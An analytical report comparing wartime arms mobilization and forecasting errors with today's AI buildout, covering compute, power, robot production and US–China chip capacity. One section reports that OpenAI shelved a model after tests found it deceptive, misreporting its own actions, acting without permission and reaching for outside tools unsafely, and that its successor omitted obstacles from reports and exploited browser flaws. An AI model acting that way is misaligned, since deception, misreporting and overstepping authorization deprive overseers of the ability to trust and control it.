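Congress voted in public, and a foreign attaché could read about most of the rest of the mobilization in the newspapers. The earliest signs were also the vaguest. An appropriation showed that the United States meant to rearm. A large order for machine tools gave a much better indication of what a factory would soon make, but less than a year's warning.

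Official targets were poor forecasts. Judging by the tank goal for 1942 and the arms programme for 1943, an observer needed to discount announced targets by a quarter to a half.

A rival could also have learned something about timing from what a country bought. Harrison finds that Germany bought weapons and stocks for immediate campaigns. Its opponents could not choose when or where to fight, so they produced some weapons immediately and built new industrial capacity for a later year. A rival who counted only finished American tanks in 1941 would have missed the plants and tools that were about to make many more.

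How well a rival could have predicted the timing depends partly on why American production started slowly. A foreign engineer could have estimated the building time that Landon-Lane and Rockoff emphasize, but could not have known that Pearl Harbor would end the political dispute over car production.

### Churchill's four-year rule

Winston Churchill described national munitions production as a four-year task that yields almost nothing in the first year, a little in the second, a great deal in the third and as much as the country needs in the fourth.

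This fits the American case well if 1940 is the first year. By Goldsmith's figures, output in 1940 to 1943 was 4, 11, 48 and 90 per cent of the 1944 level. But the fit depends heavily on the starting date. If the count begins at Pearl Harbor, first-year output was already almost half the 1944 level, because the country had spent the previous year and a half building plants.

Britain fits the rule less well. It began to rearm in 1935, but until March 1938 the government insisted that rearmament must not disturb normal trade, and until March 1939 it did not plan for a large army. In 1935–9 British arms output averaged less than 5 per cent of its 1944 level. If the count starts in 1939 instead, output reached 32 per cent of that level in the second year. The rule seems to work only if the count starts when a government commits much of its economy to arms, and that moment can be hard to identify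 at the time.

British planners made a similar forecast for their own forces. According to the official history's chapter *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe*, the military programmes of 1939, 1940 and 1941 all implied a turning point soon after the end of 1941, when the forces could be expected to reach their planned strength. British defeats continued through much of 1942, until the victory at El Alamein that autumn. The planners were right to within a year, though they could not have known that the Soviet Union and the United States would be fighting beside them by then.

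### Four kinds of error

A forecast of an enemy's arms production can go wrong in four ways. As a rough model,

arms produced = B × w × c × k

where B is the size of the economic base, w is the share of it that the government will put into arms, c is the fraction of the conversion complete by a given date, and k is the fraction of production that survives enemy attack. Small errors multiply. A planner who sets each factor a fifth too low will expect only 41 per cent of the true output.

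| | Size of the base | Speed of conversion | Will to convert | Ability to continue under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German view of the Soviet Union | Too low | Much too low | Much too low | Much too low |
| German view of the United States | Roughly right | Roughly right, except for ships | Too low in some reports | Too low for shipping |
| Japanese view of the United States | Roughly right | Roughly right, except for ships | Much too low | Hardly tested |

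Japan's own economy belongs in the last column too, since Japanese planners greatly overestimated how well their merchant fleet would survive.

The German miscount of Soviet divisions only partly fits this scheme, because many of the divisions that surprised Halder existed before the invasion. But a correct count would not have prepared German leaders for 1942.

Harrison's accounts of the Soviet economy show that the share of national product spent on defence mattered most. By 1942 Soviet national product had fallen to 66 per cent of its 1940 level. If defence had still taken 17 per cent, as in 1940, defence spending would have fallen by a third. Defence took 61 per cent instead, so spending rose to about 2.4 times its 1940 level. A German planner who predicted the loss of output exactly could therefore still have badly misjudged the army he would face.

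The attacks also made their victims willing to do more, as Pearl Harbor did in the United States and German brutality did in the Soviet Union. Japan and Germany had judged their enemies partly by how those countries behaved before the attacks.

### Were Allied forecasts any better?

The Allies made some of the same mistakes. The day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Roosevelt that his military advisers expected Germany to win in one to three months. British planners had made the opposite error before the war, overestimating the damage German bombers could do to London.

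In the winter of 1941–42, American officials wanted to know whether Germany could defeat the Soviet Union before American strength arrived. Analysts at the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a new intelligence agency, studied whether poor supply had held the Germans back in 1941. The CIA article *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* describes their method.

1. They divided the campaign into eight periods and the fighting into seven types, then estimated how many days each kind of division had spent in each type. They had so little information that they followed the divisions partly through the *New York Times*.
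2. They estimated the supplies a division used each day. An infantry division in the most intense fighting supposedly needed 1,364 tons.
3. They multiplied the two to get total requirements.
4. They worked out how many trains the captured railways could run and compared the railways' capacity with the requirements.

The analysts concluded that the Germans had suffered local and temporary shortages but no general one. They were right, although most of their important numbers were far too high. They started with 195 German divisions, when there were 141. For part of August they calculated that the Germans had used about 66,000 tons of ammunition a day, eight times the amount in Halder's diary. They thought the railways could bring 275 supply trains a day to the main bases, but Halder recorded an average of 59 in September.

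The analysts had overestimated both supply and demand by several times, so their estimate of the balance was roughly right, mostly by luck. Their biggest mistake was probably assuming that Germany replaced most of its losses, when its armies had fallen to about half their original combat strength. They did correctly warn that poor winter transport might delay or weaken the German offensives of 1942.

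Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, finds that American observers correctly judged Japan too weak in industry and resources to win a long war, but underestimated its aircraft, pilots and tactics. In the 1920s the Japanese navy answered the American attaché's written questions in detail and let visitors into factories and hangars. After 1937 it became much more secretive, and observers relied on an outdated belief that Japan could only copy foreign designs.

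Earlier historians, among them John Dower, put more of the blame on racism. Pyke thinks secrecy was the main cause of the errors and that prejudice filled the gaps in what observers knew. This is persuasive because the assessments got worse as information became scarcer, though secrecy does not explain why observers assumed such a low level of Japanese ability. Pyke also argues that the successful economic forecasts mattered more than the errors, since the United States planned to fight a long war. The errors still did serious harm in the first months.

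Errors as large as Germany's were therefore fairly common, but Germany relied unusually heavily on its forecast. Its army invaded with supplies for one short campaign, so it could not easily recover if the Soviet Union survived. When Wedemeyer wrongly assumed a Soviet defeat, he planned a larger American army than the country needed. His plan could have wasted men and materials, but his superiors had time to correct it.

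### France in 1940

France's defeat shows how little economic strength can matter when a war ends quickly. In 1938, Britain and France together had about a third more GDP than Germany, excluding Austria and the colonies. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, eight months after Britain and France declared war, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Machine tools that an American factory ordered in September 1939 might only just have arrived by then.

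According to Harrison, the main aim of German Blitzkrieg was to win before an enemy could mobilize its resources. Germany's opponents would have needed to rearm much more than Germany did in peacetime to be sure of stopping it without an expensive war. French rearmament was small even relative to the country's economy.

If Mearsheimer is right in *Wealth and Power* to credit German strategy, France did not lose simply because it had too few weapons. Another year of production might have given France a stronger army, but it might still have made the same mistakes. In 1940 it had too little time to recover from them. The Soviet Union lost far more soldiers in 1941 than France did in 1940, but it had room to retreat and factories beyond German reach. Britain was protected by the Channel. After the armistice, Germany could use French industry for its war effort.

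A forecast of when a country will become strong is useful only if the country survives until then. France would have looked promising on almost any measure of its economy and most measures of its army.

### Do measures of national power predict outcomes?

Political scientists have tested whether general measures of power predict who wins. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. To compare two countries, researchers often use the capability ratio,

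CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, find that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. The components evidently hold useful information that the simple ratio loses. But the ratio improves so little on guessing that a tenfold gain may still be modest. Many militarized disputes also involve only threats or brief clashes, so the ratio's failure to predict their outcomes does not show that it would fail in a long industrial war.

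In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to gross measures such as population and GDP because a large, poor country must use much of what it produces to support its own people. He prefers net resources, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities, which he approximates by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The next table compares this product, calculated from Harrison's figures for 1938, with munitions output in 1943.

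| Ratio | GDP, 1938 | GDP × GDP per head, 1938 | Munitions, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Germany | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union to Germany | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom to Germany | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| United States to Japan | 4.7 | 12.3 | 8.4 |

Beckley's measure does better than GDP for the United States and Germany, but it badly underestimates the Soviet Union. It allows for the resources needed to feed a poor population, and the Soviet government freed some of those resources by letting people go hungry. Four comparisons from one war cannot settle which measure is better in general. Neither measure would have predicted that American arms output would still be below Germany's in 1941.

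Kitchen (2026) argues in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that a single score is the wrong tool for forecasting. Scholars choose the components and their weights more or less arbitrarily, and a country cannot easily turn one kind of strength into another. A score based on current military spending also ignores weapons bought earlier, which would have been a serious mistake when assessing Germany in 1940. GDP can change for reasons unrelated to power, as when Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014 and its GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight.

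These are good objections to using one number to predict the result of a battle or a crisis. They are weaker when the number is used to predict total production in a long war, since the major powers' shares of munitions in 1944 were close to their shares of prewar GDP. Mearsheimer thinks the balance of resources matters especially when each side is trying to wear the other down.

He also disagrees with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars break out largely because states misjudge their relative strength. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union fits this theory, but Japan's attack on the United States fits it poorly, because Japanese leaders knew their country was weaker.

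Kitchen recommends assessing each area of competition separately and then using simulations to test how each side might use its advantages. Japan's Total War Research Institute ran a similar exercise in the summer of 1941, with little apparent effect on the government's decision to go to war.

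## What corresponds to latent and fielded power in an AI buildout?

In an AI buildout, latent power corresponds to money and industrial capacity, including electricity supply, and fielded power corresponds to AI systems that organizations rely on. Developers buy chips and electricity and use them in data centers to train models. Companies, laboratories and armed forces then have to fit those models into their work. A country can have plenty of capital and electricity but few AI systems that anyone relies on, much as the United States in 1940 had a huge car industry but only 28 tanks ready for combat.

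### The five steps compared

| Step | Wartime mobilization | AI buildout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government money and orders | Capital, electricity and chip manufacturing |
| 2 | Plant and machine tools | Data centers |
| 3 | Munitions | Trained models |
| 4 | Equipped and trained units | Models integrated into organizations |
| 5 | Units in the theatre of war, with supplies | Systems in reliable military, economic or research use |

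Several authors support parts of this comparison. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a nation's AI capability with its air power. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that armed forces need a strong civilian industry to make full use of a technology like AI. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use wartime production to estimate how quickly factories could make robots. But the five-step sequence is an inference from the wartime record, as is the parallel between training a division and integrating a model into an organization.

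The analogy is weakest at the third step. Clancy and Naugle liken training a model to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and running the model to flying one. On that view, a trained model is closer to a blueprint than to a finished weapon. Its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, so counting a country's models the way one counts tanks would be misleading. The same chips can also both train a model and run it, whereas the machine tools that made tanks could not be used as weapons.

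Clancy and Naugle propose measuring national power in AI by the computing capacity available to run it and by the number of leading models a country has in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. These are useful measures of the first three steps, but a country could score full marks on them even if its armed forces and companies had never learned to use its models.

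### Chips, electricity, water and people

A data center needs several inputs at once, and some take longer to obtain than others. Clancy and Naugle describe a cycle that applies to each.

1. Wider use of AI raises demand for chips, electricity, cooling water and skilled workers.
2. Demand for one of these exceeds the supply, and the shortage prompts investment.
3. New capacity arrives after a delay, which differs from one input to another.
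4. If enough arrives, growth continues and creates the next shortage. If it does not, growth stalls.

A country with many chips can therefore grow quickly for a time and then run short of electricity. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shape, levelling off as resources run out, though a country can postpone this by using foreign data centers, models or workers. Their model is qualitative and doesn't specify how long the delays last, so it can explain why a buildout stalls but can't predict when it will.

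The simplest version of the problem is a minimum. If every chip needs the same amount of electricity and water, the number of chips a country can run is

N = min(C, E / e, W / w)

where C is the number of chips it has, E and W are the electricity and water available, and e and w are the amounts each chip uses. Suppose the chips arrive after one year but the power supply takes three. The chips sit idle for two years, and they lose value while they wait. The research organization Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). By the time the electricity arrived, new chips would offer twice as much for the money. The Chicago engine plant that still lacked a quarter of its machine tools in late 1943 had a similar problem.

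Older data centers are only a partial solution. Clancy and Naugle report that a rack of AI servers draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, and sometimes up to 250, and that racks above about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. Many existing buildings cannot supply that much power or remove that much heat without major upgrades, just as few car factories had floors strong enough for tank assembly.

Data centers are also exposed to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat. Nobody could move a data center the way the Soviet Union moved its tank factories, because the new site would need a comparable power supply. The models inside are much easier to save, since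 their owner can keep copies elsewhere.

### How compute differs from arms factories

Commercial data centers can switch uses without retooling, so one that serves paying customers could, in principle, run a government's models the same day. The American car industry, by contrast, took about five months to convert. But a site built to answer users' questions may be poorly suited to training a large model, because Clancy and Naugle's supplementary figures put racks for training at 100 kilowatts or more and racks for running models at 15 to 30.

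The owners of the compute would also have customers to serve, as the carmakers did in 1941, so a government that wanted it would have to outbid those customers or use legal powers to displace them. Reassigning compute could be slow before an event like Pearl Harbor and very fast after one.

AI models can be copied, which removes another large source of delay. Ford had to alter its tools for changes to the B-24, whereas an AI developer can change a model once and replace every copy. Forethought points out that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful new model almost immediately, but would need years to build millions of robots. Each running copy still occupies chips, so a developer can add copies quickly only while it has spare compute.

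Because chips become outdated quickly, a country that starts late can catch up most of the way by matching its rival's spending. Suppose two countries spend the same amount on equally good chips every year, but one started many years earlier. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, each year's purchase adds about 1.4 times as much capacity as the one before. Even if no chip ever fails, the late starter has half its rival's capacity after two years and three quarters after four. With weapons of constant value, equal spending would never have closed the gap.

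In practice, chips also go out of use. Clancy and Naugle wrote in 2026 that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, was already nearing the end of its life. A country's recent purchases are therefore a better guide to its compute than its total spending over a decade, and a leading country that stopped buying chips would quickly lose its advantage.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: built but not released

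OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release because of safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives the main reasons. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

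OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model was otherwise an improvement, writing better and doing more complex work on its own. With the data centers built and the model trained, OpenAI had completed the third step of a buildout, but it did not trust the model enough to give it to customers.

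OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and had recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects.

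OpenAI had hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model in later versions. Training a base model is the first stage of training and usually the most expensive. If GPT-6.2 is built on the same base model, OpenAI lost little except time. If OpenAI trained a new one instead, GPT-6.1 looks more like the tank design that the Army abandoned before Chrysler could start making it.

Even after the release, customers could not use everything the new model could do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra used known browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response, and acknowledged that this made the new model less useful than the old one for permitted security work. The test scores alone would have overstated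 what most customers had gained.

The new model left obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and in early tests it was less resistant to attempts to get around its rules. Before expanding its own use of the model for programming, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' work and can stop it.

A delay of seven weeks is much shorter than the year or more that many American divisions spent at home. But the comparison understates AI's delay, because a public release only makes a model available. A company or an army still has to decide what to trust it with, connect it to its own systems and train its staff. Researchers inside an AI laboratory can use a model before its public release, so research use could come well before military use, and outsiders who count only released models might miss that early use.

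### Slow adoption by armed forces

If AI follows the precedent of electricity, it will transform armed forces slowly. Ding and Dafoe treat both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and depend on changes in other technologies to deliver most of their benefits. American factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized production. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

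Armed forces were also slow to integrate radio. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but in 1914 the navy's worldwide network was still patchy. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had promoted electricity since the 1880s, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

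Ding and Dafoe also argue that a strong military cannot adopt such a technology on its own. Before the First World War, the Russian armed forces sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and developed advanced electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on imports for important components, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian radio messages.

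General backwardness might explain this failure equally well, so Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain with submarines. The test is helpful, but it is imperfect because Russian submarines also depended on German engines.

Other scholars expect commercial AI to narrow the gaps between armed forces. Michael Horowitz argues that if military systems stay close to civilian ones, the technology could spread quickly and leave the first user with little advantage. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is much easier than using it throughout an organization. Russia, for example, could not buy thousands of experienced electricians the way it could buy dynamos.

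They date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge in a footnote that adoption may be speeding up.

Ding and Dafoe's dates also suggest that the first serious uses could come much earlier. British naval radio took about 14 years to go from first equipment to wide use. Submarines, which they present as the quicker kind of innovation, took about 13 years to go from the first modern boat in 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies. Electricity, the general-purpose technology, was therefore hardly slower among early adopters. Most of the difference came from air forces and armies that adopted electrical equipment decades later. A rival worried about losing its chance to act would care more about the early adopters.

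AI also has an easier path than electricity did, because most organizations already have computers and networks. But they must still decide who may act on a machine's advice and who answers for its mistakes. Similar questions of authority delayed the US Navy's adoption of radio until the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders forced the change.

### How fast could factories make robots?

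Software alone cannot assemble vehicles or build power stations. Denain and Rivière ask how quickly factories could supply robots if a sudden advance enabled robots to do most manual work. They begin with earlier surges in demand. In their figures, a multiplier of 2 means that production doubled each year. The last column shows the multiplier after demand surged divided by the multiplier before.

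| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World production of small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

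Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks sped up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Synthetic rubber is far above that range because the industry started from almost nothing, and even with government money it took four years to build. The drone figure is slightly below the range.

A single multiplier doesn't show how growth changes from year to year. The 4.47 for American tanks equals the average annual growth from 1940 to 1943 in Wanek's figures, but production grew about twelvefold in the first of those years, sixfold in the second and by less than a fifth in the third. The early growth was possible only because the country had been making so few tanks.

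If the range applies to robots, factories could double their output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months, and of established products such as robotic arms every 10 to 16 months. Output of humanoid robots is harder to project because factories made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

The delay can't be shorter than the time needed to build or refit factories. With strong demand and ample money, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China, though 10 to 12 is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Refitting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, about as long as the Detroit Tank Arsenal took to build. The arsenal then needed roughly another ten months to reach full operation, so trial production is a poor measure of when large deliveries begin.

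Precision gears could be a bottleneck like machine tools in 1940. A humanoid robot needs them at its main joints, and world production of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, even if robot makers got all of it. That is 30 times the current output of humanoid robots, so gear supply would not limit production immediately.

Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The wartime multipliers alone had given 10 to 30 million. The new estimate is lower because of the same conversion lag, as companies would spend much of the first year building capacity.

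They are cautious about the wartime comparison. It may be too optimistic for robots, because a government at war can redirect whole industries, or too pessimistic, because demand for machines that replace human labour could exceed anything in their table. Their estimates assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

### Could AI speed up industry itself?

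Unlike tanks, AI models may help build their successors. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, meaning that it can contribute to improving AI systems. OpenAI set that threshold itself, so the rating reflects the company's own view of what the model can do and doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

Forethought argues, in what it calls a rough research note, that a similar feedback could eventually transform physical industry in three stages. It expects this process to begin later and run more slowly than improvements in AI software.

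1. AI directs human workers. Better workers' methods, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace human labour in factories and build more robots and more factories.
3. Very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long robots would initially take to double their numbers. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces output worth about half as much as its buildings and machinery. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

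The second estimate compares a robot's cost with the value of its work. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It might cost $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and cheaper planning by AI shortens it to about one year. An appendix nevertheless gives the likely initial doubling times as "on the order of a few years".

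Growth would then accelerate as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought estimates that the robot population would probably double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks the rob
 doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks.

The strongest objection from the wartime record is that one sector can grow much faster than the economy that supplies it. American munitions output grew about 25-fold between 1940 and 1943, but the economy as a whole only about doubled between 1938 and 1944. Arms factories grew so fast because they drew steel, workers and tools from everything else. Forethought supports its estimate by noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but those industries also relied on a much larger economy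 for their materials and power. Robots that had to reproduce the mines, power stations and railways behind their own factories would have no larger economy to draw on.

Denain and Rivière's projections need the same caution because they cover a single product, humanoid robots, that starts from a tiny base. Their lower range for 2030 implies that production would double every 9 to 12 months after 2027, even without robots building robots. They do expect robots to speed up construction and the supply of parts after the first few waves of production, so they disagree with Forethought more about the next few years than about the direction of change.

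The tenfold gain in the first stage also looks high. About twofold comes from additional workers, so output per worker would have to rise roughly fivefold. Even in Soviet arms plants, it rose only 2.3-fold between 1940 and 1942. AI might direct work better than Soviet managers did, but workers would still have to wait for materials and machines. Forethought accepts that regulation and people's ability to adapt could slow this stage, and that a single type of equipment that improves slowly could hold back the later stages.

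Its timetable is very sensitive to the starting assumptions. Let T be the initial doubling time and n the number of doublings before it halves. Ignoring physical limits, the time until growth becomes almost instantaneous is

nT × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2nT

That takes two years if the initial doubling time is one year and n is 1, and 30 years if the initial doubling time is three years and n is 5. Both cases fit the ranges in Forethought's note.

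## Are the United States and China misreading each other's AI capacity?

The United States has far more AI compute than China, and outside estimates of the gap are consistent about who is ahead. Estimates of how fast China can make its own chips vary much more, as do views on how much the gap matters. China has abundant electricity and factories but too few advanced chips, so forecasters can reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures, depending on whether they look mainly at chips or at electricity.

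### China's share of the world's compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

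Ownership figures make China look weaker still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses so little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. If the highest estimate is right, China had about 50% more compute than the central estimate implies. That would be a serious intelligence error, but it would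 not reverse a seven-to-one American lead.

### Forecasting Huawei's output

The best-known forecast of Chinese chip production is Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips Huawei might make each year by the calculations per second that Huawei's plans list for each chip. He then compared the total with the same figure for Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

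The next table shows his high case for Huawei. The last row, calculated from the others, gives the power of an average Huawei chip relative to an average Nvidia chip.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's compute as a percentage of Nvidia's | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Power of a Huawei chip as a percentage of a Nvidia chip | 28 | 14 | 5 |

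Huawei's share of compute falls even though its production grows faster than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips improve and Huawei's hardly do. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. In his median case, McGuire assumed half as many Huawei chips and estimated the company's share at below 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent by 2027.

Outsiders can only estimate what Huawei has made since. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high case. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million from Huawei, halfway between his low and high cases, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, fewer than he assumed. Measured in H100-equivalents, the 2026 forecasts are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. So far, McGuire's high case has been more accurate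 than his low case.

Other forecasters had also expected fewer chips. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch's later figure for Huawei alone. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000.

But much of the surprise came from foreign parts, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Huawei's main chip in 2025 used processors that Huawei had bought from Taiwan's TSMC through a shell company. It also used South Korean high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies had stockpiled this memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Of that year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another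 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output could be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. Epoch's equivalent figure for 2026, counting only what Chinese high-bandwidth memory can support, is about half a per cent, so Huawei's share would double. The 4 per cent figure also includes output that uses foreign and slower memory, so comparing it with the 1 per cent would wrongly suggest that Chinese production will shrink.

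Comparing one company from each country also overstates China's relative capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in all of 2026.

### When could China catch up?

Let R be Nvidia's annual output divided by Huawei's, and let h and n be the factors by which Huawei's and Nvidia's output grow each year. The number of years until they are equal is

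ln(R) / ln(h / n)

Epoch forecasts that Nvidia's output will be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028 (R ≈ 100). It expects the gap in domestically supported output to halve between 2026 and 2028, which means Huawei's output would rise about 40% a year relative to Nvidia's (h / n ≈ 1.4). If that continued, Huawei would catch up about 13 years later, around 2041. If Huawei's output doubled every year relative to Nvidia's, it would catch up in about seven years, around 2035. Nobody can forecast the relative growth rate well enough to choose between those dates.

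Epoch also modelled a case for 2030 that was very favourable to China, with an 18-fold increase in the wafers China devotes to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia would still have made roughly seven times as many two years earlier, in 2028.

Bernstein Research projects that Chinese production capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Exceeding domestic demand would be a much smaller achievement than matching American compute, and the projection is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecast. Huawei said in the autumn of 2026 that it could not meet demand in China.

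### Electricity, materials and factories

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), presents China's position as much stronger. They think Washington concentrates on chips, cloud computing and models because the United States leads in them, and overlooks the materials, power and devices that AI also needs.

According to one estimate, China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers with American chips by 2030, more than twice as much as the United States. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time. American developers face long waits for permits, grid connections and equipment.

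Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Goujon and colleagues therefore reduce the Chinese figure to the equivalent of 110 gigawatts. They call this ample to match American compute in 2030, though their figures suggest something closer to a tie. They also assume that the ratio stays roughly the same, but Nvidia claims that its newest design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before. If the ratio rose to 5, the Chinese figure would fall to the equivalent of 56 gigawatts.

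China's other advantages are in materials and manufacturing. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cables that data centers need in large amounts. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. China also makes 40 per cent of the world's older types of chip, up from about 17 per cent in 2015. A humanoid robot might contain a thousand of these chips. China's electronics factories may help it to build robots and drones quickly, much as American car plants helped to build tanks.

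China's government also supports the chip industry through a $47.5 billion national fund, and its policy calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Goujon and colleagues find these targets vague. Like Roosevelt's production targets, they are better evidence of the government's effort than of what it will achieve.

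Sales by China's five leading makers of chipmaking equipment have grown by 36 per cent a year since mid-2024, while foreign makers' sales in China have slipped. SMIC aims to expand its advanced production fivefold in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But Rhodium estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many come out defective and how much capacity Huawei gets, and a shortage of memory could still prevent Huawei from finishing them.

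### Which measure matters, and when

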